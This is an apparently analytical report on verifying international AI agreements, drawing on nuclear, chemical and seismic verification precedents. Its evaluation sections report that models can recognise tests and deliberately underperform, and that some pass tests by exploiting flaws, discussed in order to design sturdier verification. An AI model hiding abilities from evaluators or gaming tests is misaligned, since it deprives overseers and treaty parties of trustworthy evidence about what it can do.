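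Undeclared facilities could also be underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They think power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, and many repairs require someone to handle the equipment.

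A site at sea might escape notice once it was running, but its construction and maintenance would be easier to spot, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables and observers can track them. Teague and colleagues think a violator is more likely to hide a site on land, so verifiers should probably spend most of their effort there.

### What a hidden training run leaves behind

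AI monitoring has no close equivalent of environmental sampling, in which a speck of enriched uranium that survived a clean-up can reveal the forbidden activity years later. The heat from a computing cluster disappears soon after someone switches it off, and the chips may have been moved to another building by the time inspectors arrive.

The power supply is harder to remove. After bombs had destroyed and Iraqi crews had removed much of the plant at Tarmiya, the transformers still showed what kind of plant it had been. Similarly, a large substation and a cooling plant serving an empty hall would suggest that the hall had housed a cluster, and old electricity bills could show when the cluster was running. But this evidence would not distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one or from other computing.

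A verifier could compare two declared quantities that should agree, a method closer to the one that worked in North Korea. Suppose a developer presents a model with one trillion parameters and says it was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer's declared clusters could have performed only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the time available, three quarters of the work must have happened elsewhere, or the declaration is wrong. This check requires no visit to the hidden site, but it works only for models that the developer shows to the verifier. A developer could also understate the number of tokens, which nobody can read directly from the finished model.

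## Verifying what a model can do

When a developer hands over a model, a verifier can test it directly. This matters because states worry about what a model can do, and compute thresholds are only a proxy for that. For example, an agreement might forbid the release of any model that can break into a well-defended computer network. No instrument can detect such an ability from a model's parameters, so evaluators rely on tests, which give less certain results than a scale or a radiation detector.

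### What a test result means

An evaluation records how a model did on certain tasks, with certain instructions, tools and numbers of attempts. Success shows that the model can do at least that much. Failure is harder to interpret, because the instructions may have been poor, the test computer may have lacked a tool that the task needed, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done worse than it could. Evaluators call getting a model's best performance "elicitation", and they can't be sure when they have achieved it.

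The number of attempts alone can determine whether an evaluator detects a capability. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, an evaluator who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who tries 100 times has a more than 99% chance of at least one. After ten straight failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 straight failures.

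Scoring rules matter too, because models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 12 of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts the cheating as success, 48% if it counts as failure, and 55% if those 12 tasks are dropped. An agreement with a limit of 50% would have to specify which score applies. Counting the cheating as failure may not be the cautious choice, because a model that can get around a test's security has shown some skill at hacking.

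It is also unclear how far results apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results hold beyond the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results can vary for more reasons when evaluators test a whole system, or several AI agents together, than when they test a single model.

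The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. If a model had an 80% chance of hiding an ability in each test, independently of the others, 20 tests would still have an almost 99% chance of exposing it. But tests from one institute tend to look alike, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that stays inactive in a researcher's test environment and runs only on a real target.

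### Does the inspector have to be as capable as the model?

Rost thinks that these limits undermine proposals for an "IAEA for AI". An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but capability has no physical quantity to count. Tests can show that an ability is present but not that it is absent. To rule an ability out, the inspector would have to anticipate what the system might do and see through any attempt to hide it. Rost concludes that verifying capability requires an inspector as capable as the system being inspected. Such an inspector would already be hard to find in some fields. He cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, which found that models can complete cybersecurity tasks that require more than ten years of professional experience.

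Model evaluation differs from nuclear inspection, but less than it seems to. Evaluators cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, and the IAEA cannot prove that a country has no undeclared plants, as its inspectors found in Iraq in 2002. At a known site, however, physical measurement gives inspectors an upper limit, since nobody can take 8 kg of plutonium from a store that holds 5 kg. Evaluators have no equivalent measurement, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, agrees that they cannot currently put an upper limit on what a model can do.

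However, inspectors may not need to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities to enforce a rule. If an agreement forbids releasing models with a certain ability, one reproducible demonstration of that ability in a released model proves a violation. An inspector could therefore catch some violators without being able to certify that a model complies.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the inspector must be equally capable, because checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. An evaluator who doesn't know how to break into a protected computer can still put a secret code on it and see whether the model retrieves it. Similarly, an evaluator can use a computer to check some mathematical proofs without knowing how to find them. But only an expert could judge a plan to make a new pathogen, and nobody should test such a plan by carrying it out.

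Rost's argument also holds up when a model hides its abilities. An inspector with access to the parameters could train the model briefly on examples of a task to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Another AI of similar ability could help design tests, but the inspector would have to trust that AI. The skill an inspector needs therefore depends on the task and on whether the model is hiding anything. Rost's broader findings rest on one person's ratings of six cases, so he offers them as hypotheses for other analysts to check.

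### Laboratories that rivals trust

Chemical verification also relies on specialists whose work most governments can't easily repeat. The OPCW sends samples to "designated" laboratories, and a laboratory in any member state can apply for designation. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Four were temporarily suspended, so they could not receive real samples.

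Laboratories keep their status by passing proficiency tests, normally at least one a year. The organisers hide chemicals in samples that imitate those from a real investigation. According to *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, an account from the British defence laboratory Dstl, participants have 15 days to report their results after opening the samples. A laboratory needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests, and an outside body must also accredit its quality system.

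The results of the 58th test, which the OPCW (2026) published in March, show how demanding this is. The samples contained seven hidden chemicals, and only 12 of the 25 regular participants earned an A. The laboratories missed just five of 175 possible identifications outright. In another 23 cases, a laboratory named the right chemical but did not supply enough data to prove it, so it received no credit. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got the lowest grade. After an error, a laboratory must explain the cause and the remedy before it can take part again.

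The OPCW has a similar safeguard for real samples. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* (about 2014) describes how inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, analyse two on site, and set aside five in case they need outside analysis. At least two independent laboratories do any outside analysis, so that one laboratory's mistake or bias does not decide the result. The state can use its own portion to challenge the finding. A chain-of-custody record shows who held each sample and how they stored it. In investigations for the UN Secretary-General, this record runs from sampling until the sample is destroyed, according to UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*.

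After the August 2013 sarin attack in Syria, two designated laboratories each found proof of sarin in tissue from the same victim. One of them, a German military institute, later published evidence from five methods (CNTR's *Chemical Warfare Agents* (2025)). Findings that agree across laboratories and methods are much harder to dismiss than a single result.

Two designated laboratories are much less likely to make the same error than one is to make it alone. But the laboratories' test grades don't support the claim in the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) that their findings "will always be scientifically accurate". The OPCW's own chemists regard false positives as the biggest challenge, because reporting a chemical that isn't there could lead to an accusation against an innocent state.

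The OPCW's laboratory network took a long time to build. The OPCW has run proficiency tests since 1996, but its designated laboratories received no real samples until 2013 (OPCW, 2024). It began exercises on biological toxins in 2016 and finished a second trial test in March 2026, which it describes as another step towards an official test (OPCW, 2026). Analysis is also slow. After the 2018 attack in Douma, the OPCW expected analysis to take at least three to four weeks (Diplomat Magazine, *OPCW Spokesperson's Statement on Fact-Finding Mission Deployment to Douma*, 2018).

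### Joint tests by national institutes

The closest equivalent to such a network for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

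The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, testing the same model on two software platforms to see how differences in method affected the results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise in February 2025, on testing models in different languages.

The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts. In one, led by Singapore, participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether the models would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In the language where each did best, one model behaved safely in about 57% of cases and the other in 35%. In earlier exercises with ordinary conversations, the share of safe responses had reached about 99%, though the models and topics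 were different.

Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. The AI graders disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages. Without human checks, two institutes could report different levels of safety for the same model just because they used different AI graders.

Britain led the other part, in which three members tested two models on hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task. When the testers increased the randomness of the models' output, one model did worse and the other hardly changed. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers were a bigger concern, since the models ran into them on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model failed 50 tasks out of 100 and met such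 faults on 40% of those, its true score could be anywhere from 50 to 70%.

The exercises were small and meant to improve methods, not to judge the models, which remained anonymous. The United States is not listed among the participants in the third exercise, and Rost writes that it withdrew from joint testing commitments. It has not left the network, though. Its testing centre hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the centre.

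In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers automated evaluations with existing tests, such as multiple-choice questions (NAAIMES, 2026). *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists what the guidance leaves out, including tests of agents, expert attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and how to interpret results. A treaty on dangerous capabilities would need most of these.

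### A proficiency test for evaluators

Institutes could borrow several of the OPCW's practices. The table gives a possible counterpart for each.

| Chemical practice | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency tests with hidden chemicals | Institutes test a model whose abilities only the organiser knows | A planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in normal training |
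| Splitting the sample | Several institutes test the same version of a model | The developer wants few people to have access to the parameters |
| Chain of custody | A hash of the parameters and a log of every test | The verifier also needs proof that the tested model is the deployed one |
| Minimum data for each identification | Agreed effort, full transcripts and stated uncertainty | The right amount of effort changes as models improve |

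For the proficiency test, an organiser could train a model to conceal a harmless skill and give it to ten institutes along with a model that lacks the skill. The institutes' reports would show how often evaluators detect the concealed skill and how often they report it in the model that lacks it. No treaty body can currently give either rate for tests of dangerous capabilities. As in the chemical tests, an institute should get no credit for a correct answer without evidence.

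Test questions have to stay secret, or developers could train their models on them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps sealed. The company Scale AI kept its chemistry test DualChem secret for the same reason. It developed the test with the American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI put 600 questions to about 30 models, which generally answered about half correctly, while the best scored around 67%. With 600 questions, random variation in which questions are chosen is enough to make a score uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

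A country would not accept a sealed test written by its rival, so the United States and China could each contribute half the questions without seeing the other half. They would also have to run the model somewhere its developer could not record the questions, such as the isolated facilities that researchers have proposed for re-running training.

An agreement would also need to specify the minimum number of attempts, amount of computing, and days of expert work, as well as which tools evaluators use and whether they may retrain the model. Otherwise, an institute that wanted a low score could get one by making little effort. The third exercise suggests setting the computing limit at the point beyond which more computing makes little difference. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators publish enough for others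 to understand and trust the results.

Combining the institutes' results would work differently from combining those of chemistry laboratories, which should agree. If one institute gets a model to do something and four others fail, the model can do it, provided that the others can reproduce the success. Averaging the five results would understate the model's ability. If each institute had an independent 40% chance of finding a hidden ability, at least one of three would find it 78% of the time. But institutes that use the same software and guidance are more likely to miss the same things. They should probably run one shared set of tests to check that their results are comparable, then each search in its own way.

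AI models are easier to preserve for later testing than chemical samples, which can degrade within weeks. A copy of a model stays exactly the same, so a verifier that kept a sealed copy could test it again years later with better methods, if the developer allowed it.

### Who can test models now

Most outside testing depends on the developer's consent. Rost points out that the British institute cannot demand access to a model, require changes or stop a release, and that companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that in August the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models.

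The American government has nonetheless put strong pressure on companies. In June it reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* welcomed the intervention but complained that officials had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Other states could not check a decision made without such a standard, because they would not know what requirements the model had to meet.

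The European Commission has firmer legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model and its source code, and it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office also has some testing experience, as one of the three members that ran the hacking tests in 2025 (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). But the act applies to models on the European market, so a model that an American developer uses only internally may not be covered.

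Embedded evaluators could help verify what internal models can do. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They could follow a model during training and read the results of internal tests, including results the company would rather not publish. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure this kind of access produces useful results.

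An embedded evaluator has only the rights that the company grants, whereas the resident inspectors at Votkinsk could invoke treaty rights when the factory refused a scan. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. At a minimum, evaluators should be able to choose what to examine and to report a refusal publicly. For a treaty, they would also have to answer to someone other than the company or its government.

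### Rules on research

An agreement might also restrict AI research, since better algorithms would let a developer reach a forbidden capability while staying below any compute threshold. A verifier looking for banned research would have neither a large cluster nor a finished model to examine. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 measures that could help, including rewards for whistleblowers and monitoring of chip design software, but leaves open which research an agreement should prohibit.

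The main difficulty is that an experiment can need very little computing. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform that many operations in under four days, and a cluster of 100,000 does so in 25 seconds. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Inside a large declared cluster, such an experiment would be too small to distinguish from accounting error.

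But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of all large training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might make a discovery on hidden chips, but it would risk exposure by using it on a large monitored cluster. The review would not catch a group with enough hidden chips to do the final training run on them too.

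Researchers are easier to find than small experiments. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most effective ways to detect secret projects. He guesses that a legal ban would cut total frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI could read all of a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI. Full-time auditors could work on site, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different departments could also sign regular statements that no forbidden work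 was under way. These statements would be cheap, but he expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

Capability tests could provide another clue. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model performs as well as models that needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the ban began. The company may have found a better algorithm, but it may also have used better data or more computing than it declared. Researchers can't predict a model's abilities from these inputs very precisely, so Scher treats an unexpected gain only as a reason to investigate.

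Research will become harder to monitor as AI systems do more of it. A secret project would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would instead have to monitor what AI models were working on. Verifying Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successors would already require this. Scher suggests automated classifiers, but they would cover only monitored chips, and a user could disguise the work.

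Scher warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that records everything a researcher does could clearly be misused this way. A vague ban would increase that risk. It would also make violations harder to prove, because a technique that makes models cheaper to run may also make them cheaper to train, and a company could plausibly claim it wanted only the permitted benefit.

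## Scientific advice and how it differs from verification

Governments that wanted to use any of these methods in a treaty would first need experts to tell them which ones work. Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" and an "IAEA for AI" can sound alike, but the two bodies do very different jobs. Scientists do at least four jobs for international agreements:

| Job | Example | Question | What the experts work from |
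|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the state of knowledge | IPCC | What do scientists know, and how certain are they? | Published research |
| Advising a body on its methods | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | How should inspectors and laboratories work? | Research and the staff's experience |
| Designing a verification system | Group of Scientific Experts | What would it take to verify a future treaty? | Trials with real instruments |
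| Finding facts about a party | IAEA inspectors | Is this state's declaration correct and complete? | Access, samples and records |

Only the inspectors make findings about a particular state. In Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA learned that it needed access to places the state had not declared, and that a state with something to hide will resist. The other experts depend on governments to nominate members, share data or lend equipment. Governments would probably help less if the same experts might later accuse them of a violation, which is a good reason to keep the jobs separate.

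### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's authors are unpaid. Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the panel's elected Bureau makes the selection. For its seventh assessment, the IPCC chose 664 experts from 3,771 nominees. They come from 111 countries, and just over half are from developing countries and countries with economies in transition. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that 42% work at institutions in the global south.

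Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then comment on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. The authors give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the panel eventually publishes both. The IPCC (2024) counts 206,478 comments on its sixth assessment, about 286 for each of its 721 authors.

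Finally, governments approve the summary line by line, with scientists present to make sure it still matches the full report. They accept the full report as a whole, without debating its wording (IPCC, 2024). Approving the summary of the 2023 synthesis report took a week. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. *Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, finds that governments begin to shape an assessment much earlier, when they elect the Bureau and approve the outline.

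In return, governments get a text that they have all endorsed and can't easily dismiss in later negotiations. That is valuable in a summary of climate science, but in an inspection report the same procedure would let the accused state edit the findings.

The procedure is also slow. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and the IPCC planned to finish it in late 2029. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when the three main reports should appear, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*. On 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable again, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

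Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the IPCC's reports by 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that deadline. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, that a very quick process would not be inclusive. Some scientists from poorer countries struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid IPCC work. A coalition of more than 30 countries blames "entrenched interests" opposed to cutting emissions for the resistance. Both explanations may be true, and an AI panel that needed governments' approval would face the same mix of motives.

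AI could change a great deal during one such cycle. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times in six years, an increase of about a thousandfold.

### Advice for chemical inspectors

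The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advises an existing organisation whose staff can explain what they need. When a subject needs more specialists, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group. For example, the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025) records a meeting of the group on chemical forensics, held at a Finnish institute for chemical weapons verification.

The board's advice is not binding, but some of it has influenced how the OPCW verifies compliance with the convention. *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a blog post that appears to reproduce an OPCW text, says that the board's recommendations informed the analytical methods of the designated laboratories. The board also advised on the concentration limits that determine when a plant has to declare a mixture containing certain listed chemicals. A working group on education and outreach led the OPCW to create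 a separate advisory board on that subject.

The OPCW followed the board's early advice on AI mostly by studying the subject further. In 2018 the board recommended continuing to assess AI and related fields. It held a workshop in 2022 and repeated the advice more urgently in 2023. The Director-General met ten outside experts in April 2024, and the OPCW and Morocco held a conference with 190 participants that October. A temporary working group on AI began work in January 2025, almost seven years after the 2018 recommendation.

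Once it started, the group worked quickly. It had 15 members from 14 countries, a one-year mandate and three full meetings, one of them in Shanghai. The European Union and the United States helped pay for it. The group heard 26 presentations, including three in which OPCW staff explained what verification and inspection needed. The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March with 16 recommendations.

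Three of the recommendations concern verification. The group wants the OPCW to build a system that digitises and translates states' declarations and extracts relevant data, with an expert reviewing every record. It also recommends looking for other uses of AI, such as finding inconsistencies in declarations or analysing public data. Third, it recommends evaluating AI models that identify chemicals from laboratory measurements or from several sensors at once. The group wants AI to complement existing methods and leave the judgement to experts. It also urges the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, since without them it would struggle to judge the tools it buys.

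The group warned that AI and automated laboratories could change the usual signs of a chemical weapons programme, because such a programme might need fewer experts. It concluded that no single time-limited assessment could be enough in a field that changes so fast. The group studied how AI affects the Chemical Weapons Convention, not how to verify AI, but an AI inspectorate could still copy the arrangement, in which specialists work for a fixed period on questions that inspectors helped define.

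### Twenty years of preparation for a test ban

The Group of Scientific Experts worked from 1976 to 1996 to develop a verification system for a treaty on nuclear tests that states had not yet written. Assessments and advice to existing inspectors do not produce such a system. Console (2025), a member of the group, tells its history in *The GSE Story*.

Scientists had discussed the problem since the 1950s, sometimes with poor information. After the first fully contained underground test, in Nevada in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the explosion no more than 400 km away. Scientists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. At a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958, Britain proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations, but nobody built it. Inspectors would have had to check the larger events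 that the network could not identify. The Soviet Union expected 20 of these a year and the United States 100.

By 1969 seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, had concluded that stations could easily detect explosions of at least 10 kilotons anywhere in the world, and most of those between 1 and 10 kilotons, depending on the region. They thought 50 to 100 good stations might be enough. But experts went on meeting in Geneva until 1973 without producing a system. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would not produce one and that the work needed a standing group with a political mandate.

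On 22 July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, created such a group to consider "international co-operative measures to detect and to identify seismic events". The experts had to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them, the data centres that would analyse the recordings, and what all of this would cost. They did not have to say whether states should ban nuclear tests or whether any state had carried one out.

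The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude, which every station would report routinely. Level II was mainly the full recordings, which a country would send only on request, for events of particular interest. This kept the routine traffic small. In the 1970s, the experts were sending bulletins by telex over the weather services' network at 80 bits per second.

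The group then tested the system in three large trials, mainly on natural earthquakes:

| Trial | Data | Analysis | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I, mostly over the weather services' network | Experimental centres, including Washington, Moscow and Stockholm | 37 countries |
| 1991 | Levels I and II, using faster links | Up to four centres, in Australia, Sweden, the Soviet Union and the United States | 3.1 megabytes a day |
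| 1995–2000 | Continuous data, at first only seismic | One prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia | Over 50 countries and 200 facilities |

*Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* gives the number of countries in 1984. The second trial took years to prepare. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings, and in 1987 the group agreed on the trial, according to its report to the Conference on Disarmament. During the third trial, analysts at the prototype centre produced reviewed bulletins containing 99,212 events.

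When negotiations on a test ban began in 1994, the Conference on Disarmament instructed the negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, a month after the group's last meeting. The prototype centre handed its software to the new data centre in Vienna in stages, finishing in early 2002. Many of the experts joined either the staff in Vienna or the member states' technical working group.

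### Why it worked without negotiations

Part of the explanation is that the group was permanent. Dahlman chaired it from 1983, and its members met once or twice a year for two decades, so they could build each trial on the previous one. Their mandate was also narrow enough for rival governments to accept. A government could take part without committing to a treaty, and it could block any procedure it disliked because the experts decided by consensus.

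Seismology suited this arrangement well. Earthquakes happen every day, so the experts could test a network for detecting explosions without asking anyone to set off an explosion or admit to one. The data were also useful for ordinary science, and two major earthquake centres later used the bulletins from the third trial. In 1984 and 1991, both Moscow and the Washington area had a data centre, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis.

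Treaty negotiations began because the politics had changed, when the group had already met for nearly 18 years. Its preparation saved time once governments were ready, but the group did not bring about the treaty. Ringdal (1996) wrote during the negotiations that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the planned network's four technologies, largely because of the group's work. He had been the group's scientific secretary and so was not neutral, but the three trials support his claim.

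### Scientific assessments of AI

Governments have not yet set up a comparable group for AI. They have commissioned two international assessments, which are closer to the IPCC's work.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It documents the evidence and where scientists agree and disagree, and its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, and the panel will also issue shorter briefs on specific topics.

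The United Nations panel finds that developers set their own risk thresholds without standardised evaluation or external verification. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders must assess. It concludes that without such assessment, assurance that a model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

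The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. An agreement between the two leading countries could cover about 90% of this computing power, but these figures don't measure how much is in hidden clusters. The panel also reports that at several steps in the chip supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market.

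Governments did not approve the panel's text, and its members did not have to endorse every point. This helped the panel publish within a year of the General Assembly's decision, but it leaves governments freer to ignore the findings than if they had approved them line by line.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, came out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the more than 100 experts who had full control over the content of *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), but its finding about models that recognise when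 they are being tested matters for any rule that relies on test results.

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate group, gave more specific advice. Its six-page brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), argues that developers' own reports cannot replace external oversight, and includes whistleblower protection among the methods of verification. According to the United Nations University, the brief also covers the technical and logistical obstacles to verifying compute and hardware, and what multilateral bodies could do. A brief like this can list promising methods, but someone still has to build the equipment and test how often it fails.

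### The UN's absence from the laboratories

Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no meaningful presence where companies develop and release frontier models. He writes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States test models under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 UN member states should not have the same assurance. He proposes creating a small UN evaluation unit and having companies extend those agreements to it.

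Accascina is right that the UN has no such staff, but the scientific panel was never meant to provide them. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Similarly, the IPCC is not expected to measure emissions at power stations. The panel has no right to enter a laboratory, and its own report describes the institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic", which is close to Accascina's complaint.

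This defends the panel but does not fill the gap he identifies. His evaluation unit could give smaller countries information they now have to get from London, Washington or the companies. But it would do little to help verify limits on training, because it would see only the models that companies agreed to submit. It would not learn how much computing went into those models or whether there were others.

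Accascina also finds the IAEA's history encouraging, because American and Soviet agreement had seemed impossible four years before the agency opened. But the agency gained broad access only later, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

### The case for a technical group on AI verification

A group to design and test verification equipment would fill a different gap, and governments have good reason to start one now. Ansari's paper estimates that on-chip mechanisms are more than five years from wide use. If governments wait for negotiations before starting this work, they may reach an agreement years before they can verify it. Rivals also need to develop the evidence together, because China has little reason to rely on a detection rate that its own scientists have not reproduced, and the same is true of the United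 States with Chinese results.

AI monitoring could start by copying the two levels of seismic data. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose needs two readings a second. At four bytes per reading, it would produce about 0.7 megabytes a day for an entire data centre, less than a quarter of the daily traffic in the 1991 seismic trial. These readings could be the routine Level I data. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp attached to a single chip takes ten million readings a second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day at two bytes each. Its recordings could also expose parts of a model, so a state would release them only on request, for particular chips and a few minutes at a time.

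An initial trial could use public research clusters and openly available models. Each site would run a mixture of training, inference and scientific computing, while centres in several countries, including China and the United States, independently analysed the same recordings. The organisers would then hide training runs at times unknown to the analysts. This would show how often the methods miss training, how often they raise false alarms, and whether Chinese and American analysts reach the same conclusions. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips would take about seven months to accumulate the 50 million chip-hours needed to demonstrate a false-alarm rate of at most one a week on 100,000 chips. This assumes that results from small clusters also hold for large ones.

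Results from trials on university clusters may not carry over to commercial ones. Seismologists could test their methods on the same kind of earthquakes that the finished network would later record, but a university cluster may behave very differently from a commercial one with 100,000 chips. Companies would therefore have to join later trials, and they would worry about revealing their secrets. The results could also help cheats, since everyone who took part in a trial of disguises would learn which ones work. The group running the trials could publish overall detection rates and restrict the details, but rivals within the group would still see those details.

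Governments could also use the group as an excuse for delay, pointing to its meetings for years while refusing to negotiate. A consensus rule would let any member slow the group down, much as governments have held up the IPCC's timetable. A mandate of two or three years, with a trial every year, would limit such delays and suit a field in which equipment soon becomes obsolete. Some of the work would still go out of date, but procedures for signing and sharing data and for comparing analyses should last longer than any particular detector.

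These objections matter more for how to design the group than for whether to have one. A few trials on existing clusters would cost little compared with a monitoring network, and even a negative result would help governments avoid signing an agreement they couldn't verify. The UN panel could assess the results in one of its briefs, but it should not run the trials itself. Its members were chosen to assess research, while building and attacking equipment takes chip designers, security engineers and people who operate data centres.

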